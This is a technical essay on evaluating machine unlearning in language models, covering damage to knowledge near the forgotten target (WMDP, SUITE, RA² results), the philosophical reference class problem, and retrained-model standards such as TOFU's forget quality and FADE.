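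Rinberg and colleagues also found that accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on their closest neighbours. They conclude that current methods suppress particular phrasings rather than the underlying concepts, so a low WMDP score can give a false impression of removal. They describe the WMDP questions as training items, but WMDP's forget set for training is a separate collection of biology papers. The questions also approximate dangerous knowledge, while a Wikipedia article on anthrax consists largely of ordinary facts. A method that removed the dangerous knowledge and kept the ordinary facts would produce the same gap in accuracy. Rewording the WMDP questions would better test whether the methods only suppress phrasings.

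The size of the gap also depends on how distance is measured. It is smaller when the horizontal axis shows cosine similarity than when it shows rank, because ranking spreads out articles that are almost equally similar to the topic.

The curves change during training. Over eight saved versions of each model, accuracy under RMU fell steadily, while under ELM it dropped sharply and then partly recovered. A researcher who stops as soon as the forgetting score is low enough might therefore stop ELM when the damage is greatest. The choice of base model seems to matter less. ELM's curve was nearly the same in four models with 7 to 34 billion weights. Rinberg and colleagues report the same for RMU, although their description of the experiment lists only two models for it.

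Unlearning doesn't always do less damage on texts that are less similar to the forget set. Xiong, Pepe and Chang, in *Designing Controllable Benchmarks for LLM Unlearning*, measured how many of the people, places and things in a retained text also appeared in the forget set. They trained a model to forget some BBC News articles and tested it on others. Before unlearning, it did about equally well on questions with high and low overlap, but afterwards it did worse on those with low overlap. One possible reason is that their training penalized changes on retained articles, which may have protected some questions more than others. The result fits Chang and Lee's finding that unlearning didn't do the most damage on questions about the same subject as the forget set.

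### Harmless questions in a hazardous context

A prompt can also be close to the target because of the text around the question. The *Position* paper, by Thaker and colleagues, showed this when it put "SARS-CoV-2" among the wrong answers to MMLU questions and the accuracy of an RMU model fell by 28%. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, use the term "forget-adjacent utility" for a model's performance on harmless questions whose prompts contain material related to the target. They measure it in three ways:

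- They replace one wrong option in an MMLU question, as Thaker and colleagues did.
- They put a WMDP question and its answer before an MMLU question, which may be about something as remote as algebra.
- They put the label "biosecurity risk" before an MMLU question, such as one on accounting.

They compared several methods on Zephyr-7B. RMU-LAT is a version of RMU that also trains the model to keep suppressing the target knowledge when an adversary disturbs its activations. RA², their own method, replaces RMU's random target with nearby activations that the model produces on retain text. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

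| Model | Plain MMLU | Altered option | Hazardous example first | "Biosecurity risk" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| RMU | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 |

In the comparison that Ling and colleagues highlight, RMU-LAT scores higher than RMU on plain MMLU (57.5 versus 56.4) but lower when a hazardous example precedes the question (24.6 versus 29.4). A researcher who tested only on plain MMLU would probably prefer RMU-LAT, even though it does no better than guessing once the prompt contains a hazardous example.

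The reversal is uncertain because RMU-LAT's lead on MMLU is only about one point. The published standard deviations for RMU-LAT are identical to those of another method in seven of eight columns, which suggests a copying error, so this lead can't be reliably compared with the variation between runs. The difference on the other test is five points, and RMU's standard deviation there is only two. The reversal also didn't occur on a second model, Qwen3-8B, where RMU-LAT did slightly better than RMU on both tests.

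The altered prompts might be harder for any model, so the unlearned models should be compared with the original model on the same prompts. When a hazardous example comes first, the original model scores 55.9%, only 2.2 points lower than on plain MMLU, so almost all of RMU's drop is due to unlearning. Guessing would score 25%, which puts the original model 30.9 points above chance. RMU loses 85% of that margin, RMU-LAT loses all of it, and RA² loses 44%.

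The comparison matters even more for the altered options. The original model does 3 points better on these questions than on plain MMLU, presumably because it can rule out an absurd option. RMU scores 3.9 points below its own MMLU score, but 8.5 points below the original model on the same prompts. RA² appears to lose nothing by the first measure and loses 4.2 points by the second. The second measure is better because it compares two models on identical questions. RMU's loss is still far smaller than the one Thaker and colleagues found, perhaps because the two teams trained their RMU models differently.

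The label test is too small to distinguish between similar scores. The scores from single runs are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests the test has only 64 questions. The standard error would then be about 6 points, so there's no reason to believe that RA² made the model better than the original.

Ling and colleagues provide stronger evidence that MMLU can miss this kind of damage. They reversed the direction of RA²'s main training term, so that it pushed activations on forget text away from those on retain text, and changed nothing else.

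| Direction | Average WMDP score | Plain MMLU | Altered option | Hazardous example first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards retain text | 30.6 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 44.6 |
| Away from retain text | 29.3 | 57.2 | 24.9 | 25.9 |

The second model is slightly better by the usual two measures, since it has forgotten more and scores higher on MMLU. But changing one wrong option reduces its accuracy to the level of guessing.

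This doesn't show that RA² is the best method. Its average WMDP score in the main comparison was 29.5, against 27.6 for RMU, so it had forgotten a little less. In one run, a stronger forgetting term lowered RA²'s WMDP score to 28.1, but it also lowered the score after a hazardous example to 32.6, not far above RMU's. Another variant scored 28.6 on WMDP and 39.4 after a hazardous example, so weaker forgetting probably explains only part of RA²'s advantage. In one of the team's comparisons, NPO forgot about as much as RA² and scored higher after a hazardous example, at 45.3. Its MMLU score was lower, at 54.2, so the choice between them also depends on the test.

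The same tests add information to the team's experiment with less retain data. The team trained RA² on progressively smaller subsets of 500 WikiText examples, repeating examples to keep the amount of training constant.

| WikiText examples | Plain MMLU | Altered option | Hazardous example first | "Biosecurity risk" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 41.8 | 56.3 |
| 250 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 44.2 | 48.4 |
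| 100 | 55.9 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| 50 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| 25 | 56.0 | 58.1 | 51.8 | 48.4 |

Going from 500 examples to 25 made almost no difference to the MMLU score, but it raised the score after a hazardous example by 10 points and lowered the score with the label by 8. The 8-point drop amounts to about five questions and could be chance. The 10-point rise is too large to dismiss, but the model may simply have forgotten less with 25 examples, which would usually help it cope with hazardous context. Ling and colleagues give no forgetting scores for these runs that would confirm this.

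BLUR, a benchmark that Hu, Kale and colleagues published in 2025, combines a forget question and a retain question in one query. Ling and colleagues used it to compare each model's answers with the original model's answer to the retain question alone. The score, ROUGE-L recall, is the share of the words in the original model's answer that reappear in the same order in the tested model's answer.

| Model | Retain question alone | Combined query | Combined score as a share of the original's |
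|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.238 | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 0.330 | 0.021 | 9% |
| RMU | 0.563 | 0.129 | 54% |
| RA² | 0.570 | 0.167 | 70% |

Adding the forget question lowers RMU's score from 0.56 to 0.13, but it also lowers the original model's score from 1 to 0.24, because a combined query naturally gets a different answer. RMU scores 56% as high as the original model on the retain question alone and 54% as high on the combined query, so there is hardly any extra damage on the mixture. For gradient difference, the percentage drops from 33% to 9%. These ratios are rough, since any two English answers have some words in common. They suggest that RMU's weakness depends on the kind of mixture, because RMU did so badly on multiple-choice questions after a hazardous example.

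Mixed prompts can also reveal knowledge that a model seemed to have forgotten. Following Thaker and colleagues, some researchers put retain questions before a forget question to encourage the model to answer it. But when Ling and colleagues put a harmless MMLU example before WMDP's biology questions, RMU's accuracy rose only from 27.3% to 27.7%. In this case, the mixed prompts revealed no hidden knowledge, though they did expose lost abilities.

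### Subject, form and vocabulary

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests several kinds of closeness in one benchmark, SUITE. Its four targets are the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical problems and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The model must forget 25 facts about each target. Direct questions name the topic and ask for a fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the *Challenger* broke apart. Reverse questions give the fact and ask for the topic. Indirect questions refer to the topic without naming it, for example as "the disaster of January 1986". Each question has many rewordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them elicits it from the model.

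The retain questions fall into four groups:

- **Semantic tiers.** There are 16 tiers, numbered from 0 to 15 in order of increasing distance from the target. Tier 0 includes the year of the shuttle's first flight, and later tiers move on to other missions and accidents. Tiers 11 to 15 never appear in training.
- **Syntactic controls.** These have the form of a forget question but an unrelated subject, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.
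- **Lexical controls.** These share a word with the target, such as a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench.
- **General knowledge.** An example is the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

The groups help identify what went wrong. A model that fails on questions about Usain Bolt may have learned to avoid a particular form of question, while one that fails on questions about the Challenger Deep may be reacting to a particular word.

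Peleg and colleagues compared SUITE with a narrower benchmark modelled on the earlier LKF. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget the *Challenger* disaster, using only direct forget questions and retain questions from tiers 1 to 5. The narrow retain test consisted of reworded retain questions from training, while the fuller test used new questions. The table shows the percentage of retain questions each model answered correctly. PDU treats unlearning as an optimization problem with constraints. JensUn trains the model to give a refusal, and JensUn++ is the team's improved version.

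| Model | Narrow test | New questions, tiers 1–5 | Tier 0 | Tiers 6–15 | Same form | Shared word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.7 | 36.0 | 44 | 47.6 | 36 | 70 |
| Gradient difference | 44.9 | 13.6 | 0 | 18.8 | 6 | 42 |
| NPO | 76.5 | 20.8 | 16 | 38.0 | 26 | 58 |
| PDU | 46.4 | 24.0 | 12 | 34.0 | 20 | 64 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 37.6 | 0 | 44.8 | 34 | 56 |
| JensUn | 26.9 | 36.0 | 0 | 43.2 | 24 | 64 |
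| JensUn++ | 24.1 | 32.0 | 0 | 43.2 | 36 | 70 |

RMU keeps 26.1 of the original 27.7 points on the narrow test, but none of the original 44 on tier 0. Tier 0 has about 25 test questions, so the original model got 11 right and the RMU model got none. Most of RMU's other losses are on questions that share a word with the target. The RMU model malfunctions whenever the input contains "Challenger", but not when it contains "challenger". For example, it produces gibberish when asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger".

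The narrow benchmark was equally misleading about forgetting. The RMU model produced only 4% of the target facts in response to direct questions, but all of them in response to reverse questions. It had lost harmless facts about the shuttle while keeping the facts about the disaster.

A model can also score well on the narrow test by learning its answers during unlearning. NPO's score rose from 27.7 to 76.5 because the test questions were rewordings of those its retain term had trained the model on. The rise did not reflect better knowledge of spaceflight, since its score on new questions from the same tiers fell from 36.0 to 20.8. Gradient difference and PDU, which like NPO use the ordinary training loss on retained answers, show the same pattern. RMU and the two JensUn methods keep the model close to its original behaviour, and their scores on the narrow test barely rose or fell. Of the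 six methods, NPO ranks first on the narrow test and fifth on the new questions.

A general test such as MMLU can miss these losses too. In a later experiment, Peleg and colleagues used SUITE's full training data to make models forget all four topics in turn. In Llama, JensUn had the highest MMLU score, at 58.9 compared with the original model's 58.0, but its tier 0 score fell from 44.0 to 25.3. JensUn++ scored lower on MMLU, at 57.8, but its tier 0 score fell only to 38.7. In a Mistral model, PDU raised the MMLU score from 65.3 to 67.0, while accuracy on tiers 11 to 15 fell from 58.8 to 42.6.

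Those tiers are the furthest from the target, so how close the subject is to the target is unlikely to explain why the damage didn't show up on MMLU. The difference may come from the question format. MMLU lists four possible answers, while SUITE requires the model to produce one, and a damaged model may still pick the right answer from a list when it can no longer produce it. RippleBench is also multiple-choice, so it may understate losses too.

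### Better training data, but which part of it?

Peleg and colleagues next compared models trained on the narrow data with models trained on SUITE's data, testing both on SUITE. The forgetting score is the percentage of target facts that at least one question could still recover, so lower is better. The retain score is the average over all of SUITE's retain questions. The original model's retain score is 51.1.

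| Method | Facts recovered, narrow training | Facts recovered, SUITE training | Retain score, narrow training | Retain score, SUITE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 36 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

With better data, almost every method forgot more, and most also retained more. RMU still failed to forget, although it retained more than before. Peleg and colleagues conclude that training data matters as much as the choice of method.

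However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the retain set, because the forget set and some training settings also changed. SUITE adds tier 0, tiers 6 to 10, both kinds of control and general knowledge to the retain set, and reverse questions to the forget set. The reverse questions probably explain much of the improvement in forgetting, since NPO and PDU had failed on them. For gradient difference, the learning rate was ten times lower with SUITE's data, which would be expected to reduce damage whatever the retain set.

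A smaller experiment comes closer to testing the effect of the retain set alone. Peleg and colleagues trained JensUn++ several times on the same 25 facts, each time leaving out one part of the retain data and adjusting the number of passes to keep the amount of training the same.

| Left out of training | Retain score | Same form | Shared word | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.5 | 32 | 62 | 88 |
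| Syntactic controls | 48.5 | 30 | 64 | 86 |
| Lexical controls | 49.5 | 31 | 68 | 85 |
| General knowledge | 50.0 | 33 | 66 | 86 |

Every version forgot all the facts, and the retain scores differ by at most 2 points. The version without lexical controls scored higher on questions that share a word with the target. Peleg and colleagues suggest that the semantic tiers may already contain enough of the same words. No single part seems to matter much for JensUn++, though leaving out the syntactic controls did the most harm, which agrees with Chang and Lee's results on questions of similar form. The experiment covers only one topic and the method that already damaged the model least. A similar test with gradient difference, whose retain score nearly doubled with SUITE's data, would be more informative.

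### When damage near the target is acceptable

Some of the damage in these tests may be intended. An organization that wants a model to forget how to make a biological weapon may be willing to lose some ordinary virology too. Rinberg and colleagues cite the argument that a model can rebuild a dangerous skill from pieces of harmless knowledge. If so, removing the skill thoroughly would require removing some of those pieces. They therefore don't prescribe an ideal ripple curve, beyond saying that the loss should generally be large near the target and small far away.

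This argument is reasonable for virology, but it doesn't apply to every loss above. Knowing the depth of an ocean trench doesn't help anyone reconstruct the *Challenger* disaster, and knowing accounting doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Ling and colleagues define a harmless answer as one that neither conveys the forgotten knowledge nor helps anyone infer or retrieve it.

A developer who wanted a model to become less cooperative whenever a conversation turns to pathogens, even if the next question is about algebra, would presumably want a clear refusal. Ling and colleagues asked an RMU model which pigment makes plants green. Before the question, they put a note saying that the prompt came from a biosecurity review and requested no operational instructions. The model's answer began "This is a saaaa". Without the note, it correctly answered chlorophyll.

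Whether a fact belongs to the target can also be unclear. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used software to extract simple facts from MUSE, the benchmark that uses BBC articles and Harry Potter books. Each fact consists of two entities and a relation, such as "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts". About a third of the facts in the forget data also appeared in the retain data (32% for news and 34% for books). If a model still knows one of these shared facts, that counts as both a failure to forget and a success at retaining. When the shared facts were included, one measure of how much the unlearned models remembered rose from 19.7% to 26.1%. The matching is approximate, because the same three terms can mean different things in different passages, but an overlap of this size makes either score hard to interpret.

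Experiments can show that damage is avoidable by finding a method that forgets equally well with less of it. For the *Challenger* disaster, JensUn++ scored zero on tier 0 after training on the narrow data. When trained on SUITE instead, it revealed none of the target facts and scored 36 on tier 0, about two questions below the original model's 44, so most of the earlier loss was avoidable.

The evidence is weaker for hazardous biology. RA² and NPO both did much better than RMU after a hazardous example, but they had forgotten slightly less. The subject is also more entangled, because ordinary virology helps people understand dangerous viruses, while knowing the date of a shuttle's first flight doesn't help them understand its last. But Li and colleagues collected general biology texts as a possible retain set for WMDP, which suggests they hoped to keep ordinary biology. If ordinary biology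 is meant to be kept, losses on RippleBench's questions about herd immunity or DNA sequencing are side effects, even if a developer decides they are worth accepting.

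## Whether "selectively removed" has a meaning without a reference class

RMU-LAT seemed to do less damage than RMU on plain MMLU, but more when a hazardous example came before the question. Without a specified baseline, there may be no answer to which model lost its hazardous knowledge more selectively. Philosophers have long argued over a similar difficulty with probability, called the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups, and each group can give a different probability for the same event.

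### One patient, many classes

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn considered the chance that a man named John Smith will live another year. In Venn's invented figures, 98 in 100 men of Smith's age survive the year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. Smith belongs to all three classes, and each of his indefinitely many other attributes puts him in another. Venn saw no logical ground for preferring any one of them.

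The problem is mild when one class lies inside another. Venn would use the narrower class, unless it had too few members for a stable average. Classes that only partly overlap are harder. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. These statistics don't settle whether an English person with tuberculosis should go. If each class has 1,000 people and 100 belong to both, those 100 could all be among the English people who do well there, or all among the people with tuberculosis who don't, and both statistics would still be true. Venn thought the figure for tuberculosis was the better guide, because the state of the lungs probably matters more to health than birthplace, but he recognized that this judgment relies on knowledge from outside the statistics.

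Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis, that might be other forty-year-old men with the disease, or those with similar X-rays. The first letter of his name would narrow the class further, but a doctor can ignore it because it doesn't change the probability. Narrowing by a factor that does change the probability improves predictions. If an event happens in 50% of all cases, always betting on it wins half the time. If the class splits into two equal groups, in which the event happens in 25% and 75% of cases, betting against it in the first group and on it in the second wins 75% of the time.

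This makes the answer depend on which records people have kept. If there are records for two overlapping classes but none for their intersection, many philosophers follow Reichenbach and draw no conclusion. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often still possible.

Wesley Salmon looked for a reference class that doesn't depend on anyone's records. Hanna's *Objective Homogeneity Relativized* says one of his aims was to refute Carl Hempel's view that statistical explanations are relative to what people know. Salmon's *Statistical Explanation* (1971) bases explanation on statistical relevance instead of high probability. His preferred class is homogeneous, meaning that dividing it further would not change the probability of the outcome. It is also the broadest such class, which keeps out irrelevant details. Shalizi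 notes in a review that birth control pills are irrelevant to men's failure to get pregnant. Men who take the pill form a homogeneous class, but a needlessly narrow one.

J. Alberto Coffa objected that homogeneous classes don't exist. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, stated the objection more exactly, as the claim that the only homogeneous classes are trivial ones, in which every member has the attribute or none does.

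Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that adopting a different theory of probability wouldn't avoid the reference class problem, because a version of it arises whether probabilities are frequencies, physical tendencies or degrees of belief. He concluded that conditional probability is the basic notion. Smith's chance of survival *given that he has cancer* can have a definite value, even if his chance of survival has none without a condition. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies Hájek's result to medicine, arguing against a proposal to solve the problem by treating a patient's probabilities as degrees of belief.

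### Contrasts and norms

The analogy with unlearning is imperfect because Venn's classes describe Smith himself, while a retain set is something to compare the target with. Work on contrastive explanation is closer because it also involves a comparison.

Bas van Fraassen pointed out that someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why Adam rather than Eve ate it, why he ate it rather than throwing it away, or why he chose an apple rather than a pear. Each set of alternatives is a contrast class, and each calls for a different answer. Peter Lipton added that a good answer should cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the alternative. For example, paresis is a late complication of syphilis that most patients never develop. Jones's syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith, who never had syphilis, developed paresis, but not why Jones rather than Doe,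 who also had syphilis, developed it.

The same condition applies to parts of a network. In the two-neuron example, neuron A responds to any source code. This explains why deleting it harms performance on Python rather than prose, but not why it harms performance on Python rather than Java, because it harms both.

A retain set also stands for normal behaviour, and philosophers of medicine disagree about whether facts alone can determine what is normal. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, tried to define health without appealing to values. He defined a normal function as what a part of the body typically contributes to survival and reproduction within a reference class, and a disease as an internal state that reduces some function below typical efficiency. His reference class is "an age group of a sex of a species". The whole species would be too broad, because infants' skeletons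 grow and adults' don't, and women and men have different reproductive organs. But Boorse didn't think every difference needs its own class, and he counted the four main blood types as alternatives within a single design.

In *What is it to be healthy?*, Kingma (2007) asked why these are the right classes. If heavy drinkers had a class of their own, their damaged livers would be typical of it, and the theory would count those livers as healthy. Excluding that class because its members are ill would be circular, since the theory is meant to determine who is ill.

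Boorse required a reference class to be a natural class with a uniform functional design, but Kingma argued that none of these words picks out the right classes. Diseases also occur in nature. Statistical frequency doesn't help, because short-sightedness is common, while queen bees are rare but surely deserve a class. Uniformity doesn't help either, because people with the same genetic syndrome can be strikingly alike. If "design" means what is in the genes, it includes Down's syndrome.

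Kingma then imagined a rival theory that differs from Boorse's only in also using sexual orientation to define reference classes. The rival theory classifies homosexuality as healthy, while Boorse's classifies it as a disease, though Boorse denied that this makes it bad or in need of treatment. Kingma argued that no empirical fact determines which theory is right, so using either one to decide whether homosexuality is a disease presupposes the answer.

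Jakub Wiśniewski later proposed an empirical test for Boorse's classes, under which a class's shared features must not reduce survival and reproduction below the species average. Kingma (2012), in *On Elselijn Kingma's What Is It to Be Healthy?*, replied that men die at higher rates than women in nearly all societies, which suggests men might fail the test. Other defenders of Boorse argue that scientists can justify a choice between theories of health without relying on values.

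As in the heavy drinkers example, an unlearning researcher could make almost any damaged model look normal by testing it only on questions it still answers correctly.

### The argument in premises

These ideas suggest an argument about unlearning, although the philosophers above don't make it themselves:

1. A claim of selective removal compares the loss on the target with the loss on some other class of data.
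2. Different classes can give different verdicts on the same model.
3. Nothing in the model singles out one class as the right one.
4. A claim of selective removal is therefore incomplete until someone names the class.

If this is right, "selectively removed" works like "taller". "Anna is taller" is neither true nor false until the context supplies someone to compare her with.

The definition of selectivity, $S(B)$, includes a baseline $B$, so a claim that knowledge was selectively removed requires a comparison. A claim only that the knowledge was removed doesn't, but it would also be true of a model that produces only gibberish.

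Peleg and colleagues' results are better evidence for the empirical claim that verdicts differ than the uncertain RMU-LAT reversal is. After unlearning the *Challenger* disaster, their RMU model scored almost as well as before on the narrow retain test but lost all the facts closest to the target.

Showing that nothing in the model singles out a class is harder. The weights determine a probability for any text, but they don't mark some texts as the ones to keep. A model's internal structure might provide a boundary if one part handled Python and another handled everything else. But measured boundaries of this kind depend partly on the measuring tool. In Hatua and colleagues' experiment, the overlap between features for forgotten and retained authors changed with the total number of features. Kingma's point about uniformity also applies here. A network might have one real cluster for Python,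 a larger one for all programming languages and a still larger one for formal notation, and their existence wouldn't determine which one a developer should keep.

### Training data and users' requests

The model's training data is an obvious candidate for a privileged reference class. If a person asks a company to delete their records, there is a strong case for treating all the other training data as "the rest". But that case depends on the goal of the request, which is to undo the influence of those records, and not on anything in the weights.

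The case is weaker for a skill. The proportions of a training set reflect its developers' decisions about what to filter out and what to repeat. As with MMLU, an average over the whole set can also hide a serious loss. If a minority language supplied one token in 10,000, unlearning could ruin the model's ability in that language with almost no effect on the average, even though the loss would matter to the language's speakers.

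The reference class could also be the requests people make after the model's release, which are a better guide to how much unlearning affects users. But these requests differ between users. If unlearning lowers accuracy on biology by 15 points and affects nothing else, overall accuracy falls by 4.5 points for a hospital where 30% of questions concern biology, and by 0.15 points for a law firm where 1% do. Requests also change with the model, since people will stop asking for Python code if they rarely get any that works. Venn noticed a similar problem with published predictions, which can turn out false because they change how people act.

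How often a question comes up is also an imperfect measure of its importance. In Reichenbach's example, it makes sense to go to the station even if there is only one chance in three that a friend will arrive by train, because leaving the friend stranded is worse than making a wasted trip. A rare question about a drug overdose may likewise matter more than many questions about film plots. Weighting questions by importance is reasonable, but somebody has to choose the weights.

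### The retrained model as a standard

A more serious objection appeals to the ideal result of unlearning, a model that behaves exactly like one that never saw the forget set. Such a model has lost exactly what it should have, so a reference class seems unnecessary.

The retrained model does correct a fault in $S(B)$, which counts every loss on the baseline as damage. A model trained without Python files would probably be slightly worse at Java too. Suppose the original model solves 80% of a set of Java exercises, a retrained model 74% and the unlearned model 70%. Only 4 of the 10 points lost are then unnecessary damage from the unlearning method.

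It also gives a better target for forgetting than a score of zero. Before Maini and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B about TOFU's invented authors, its answers scored 0.36 for word overlap with the right ones, presumably because a plausible answer repeats much of the question. Afterwards they scored 0.98. A model that scored 0.36 after unlearning would therefore behave more like one never trained on those authors than a model that scored zero would.

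TOFU uses this standard in a measure called forget quality. The retrained model here is an existing language model that Maini and colleagues trained further on the retained authors only. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each question in the forget set, take a paraphrase of the right answer, $\tilde a$, and five wrong answers in the same format. GPT-4 wrote both. The paraphrase avoids giving the model credit for wording it saw in training.
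2. Calculate the truth ratio, which compares the average probability of the wrong answers with that of the paraphrase. Here $q$ is the question, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of wrong answers and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer:

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a\in\mathcal{A}}P(\hat a\,|\,q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\,|\,q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

3. Do this for the unlearned and the retrained model, and compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap $D$ between their cumulative distributions. Its *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from one distribution, is the forget quality.

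A low ratio means the model still favours the right answer, and a high *p*-value means the test doesn't distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one.

That is weaker than showing that the models are alike. With $n$ questions, the *p*-value is roughly $2e^{-nD^2}$, so the same gap counts more against unlearning when the forget set is larger. A gap of 0.2 gives about 0.40 for the 40 questions about two authors, but 0.0007 for the 200 questions about ten. Very different models can also get a high *p*-value. When Maini and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi on the same authors and compared their truth ratios on those authors, the *p*-value was 0.90.

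Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, criticized forget quality for depending on fixed answers. (The "reference" in their title is an answer key, not a reference class.) They used gradient ascent to remove two TOFU authors from a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is best. But the model recited original answers word for word, including the answer that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When the team replaced the metric's paraphrased answers with the original ones, the score fell to −31.05.

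The example shows that the score can improve without forgetting, but not that such a model passes the test, since −5.03 is well short of the usual threshold of *p* = 0.05. The last figure is puzzling because Cho and colleagues describe the scores as base-10 logarithms, and the *p*-value for two sets of 40 ratios can't fall below about $10^{-23}$, even if the sets don't overlap at all. They may have used natural logarithms or a larger sample. Neither would change the more telling fact that the model recited the answers.

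Their alternative is FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence). For a prompt $c$, they sample 100 answers from each model and calculate how likely each model finds the other's answers. With $p_r$ for the retrained model and $p_u$ for the unlearned one,

$$\text{FADE}(c)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x|c)}{p_u(x|c)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x|c)}{p_r(x|c)}\right]$$

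This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, added together. It is zero only if the models give every answer the same probability.

Randomness in training makes a difference of zero unattainable, so Cho and colleagues also compared retrained models that differ only in their random seeds. The probability of a single answer can vary widely between them. When asked for the profession of one author's father, three such models gave "a professional videographer" probabilities of about 30%, 6% and 0.2%. But the model unlearned with DPO, which had learned to prefer refusals, gave that answer a probability of less than one in a million.

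None of the five methods brought FADE close to the level found between retrained models, and gradient ascent and gradient difference moved it further away as training went on. With the inverted hinge loss method, forget quality for 20 authors was nearly perfect, but the model answered the question about the father by repeating "the". Cho and colleagues ran all five methods at the same learning rate, so lower rates might have done better.

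The results for image models were similar. The table compares four methods of removing Van Gogh's style. The second column is the share of images generated from Van Gogh prompts that a classifier did not label as Van Gogh.

| Model | Not recognized as Van Gogh | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 108.2 |
| Retrained, compared with another seed | 99% | 1.9 |
| EDiff | 98% | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 209.4 |
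| SalUn | 26% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 88% | 149.2 |

All four unlearned models were further from the retrained model than the original was. The retrained models drew in a consistent but wrong style, while EDiff and ESD produced images with hardly any style.

A model can have a worse FADE score and still suppress a secret better. Suppose a retrained model guesses the secret correctly 10% of the time and the original model reveals it 90% of the time. FADE between them is about 3.5. Suppose also that a third model refuses to answer 99.9% of the time, while the retrained model refuses only 0.1% of the time. If the third model's remaining answers match the retrained model's guesses, it reveals the secret about once in 10,000 attempts, but its FADE is about 13.8. FADE suits someone who wants the model to behave as if it had never seen the data, but someone who only wants to keep the secret from coming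 out would prefer the model that refuses.

Researchers have begun to use FADE. *TILDE* (2026) reports it for artistic styles, together with accuracy on related concepts such as Impressionism. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still report the older measure, forget quality.

### Which prompts, and retrained without what?

Evaluators using FADE don't have to choose an answer key, but they still have to choose the prompts. Cho and colleagues define successful unlearning as matching the retrained model on every possible input. A model that did this would match on any set of prompts, and the objection would succeed. No method they tested comes close, and when the match is imperfect, the average FADE depends on the prompts. Suppose model X has a FADE of 2 on forget questions and 6 on Java questions, while model Y has 5 and 1. X is closer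 to the retrained model on the forget questions, but Y is closer on an equal mixture, with an average of 3 against 4.

Cho and colleagues calculate FADE mainly on the forget set and suggest the retain set for measuring utility. TOFU makes the same division. Its forget quality score uses only the forget questions, so Maini and colleagues add a score called model utility, which combines three measures on each of TOFU's three other datasets. TOFU therefore specifies three reference classes even though it has a retrained model to compare with. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so that one very low value has a large effect. Eight values of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.48.

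An unlearned model that resembles the retrained model on one measure may not resemble it on another. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) examined 170 unlearned models that had not collapsed. Of these, 132 moved closer to the retrained model in their accuracy on forget and retain questions, but 159 moved further from it in their internal activations. At least 121 models must have done both.

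The standard also depends on which data was left out when the model was retrained. In the image experiment, the retrained models were trained on none of the three target styles, while each unlearning run removed only one. The retrained models all started from Stable Diffusion, whose original training data presumably included Van Gogh's paintings, so his work was missing only from the later round of training.

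This is a bigger problem when the target is a capability. A model retrained without Python files might still learn some Python from tutorials and forum posts. Leaving those out too would remove some general explanations of programming. Leaving out all source code would also remove Java. Each choice defines a different retrained model, and the developer can't choose between them without first deciding how much of programming belongs to the target.

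A model trained on carefully filtered data may still be able to answer questions about what was removed. In the *Validity-Gated* experiments, the retrained model still answered 77–85% of the forget questions, because it could infer some of the answers from retained data. This is acceptable if the goal is to undo the influence of particular examples. But if the developer wants the model to be unable to answer, an unlearned model that perfectly matched the retrained one would still fail.

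Maini and colleagues recognized some of these limits. They asked what it would mean to forget a former president or a pop star who appears throughout the training data, and they excluded unlearning behaviours from their benchmark. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* notes that WMDP doesn't compare models with a retrained one.

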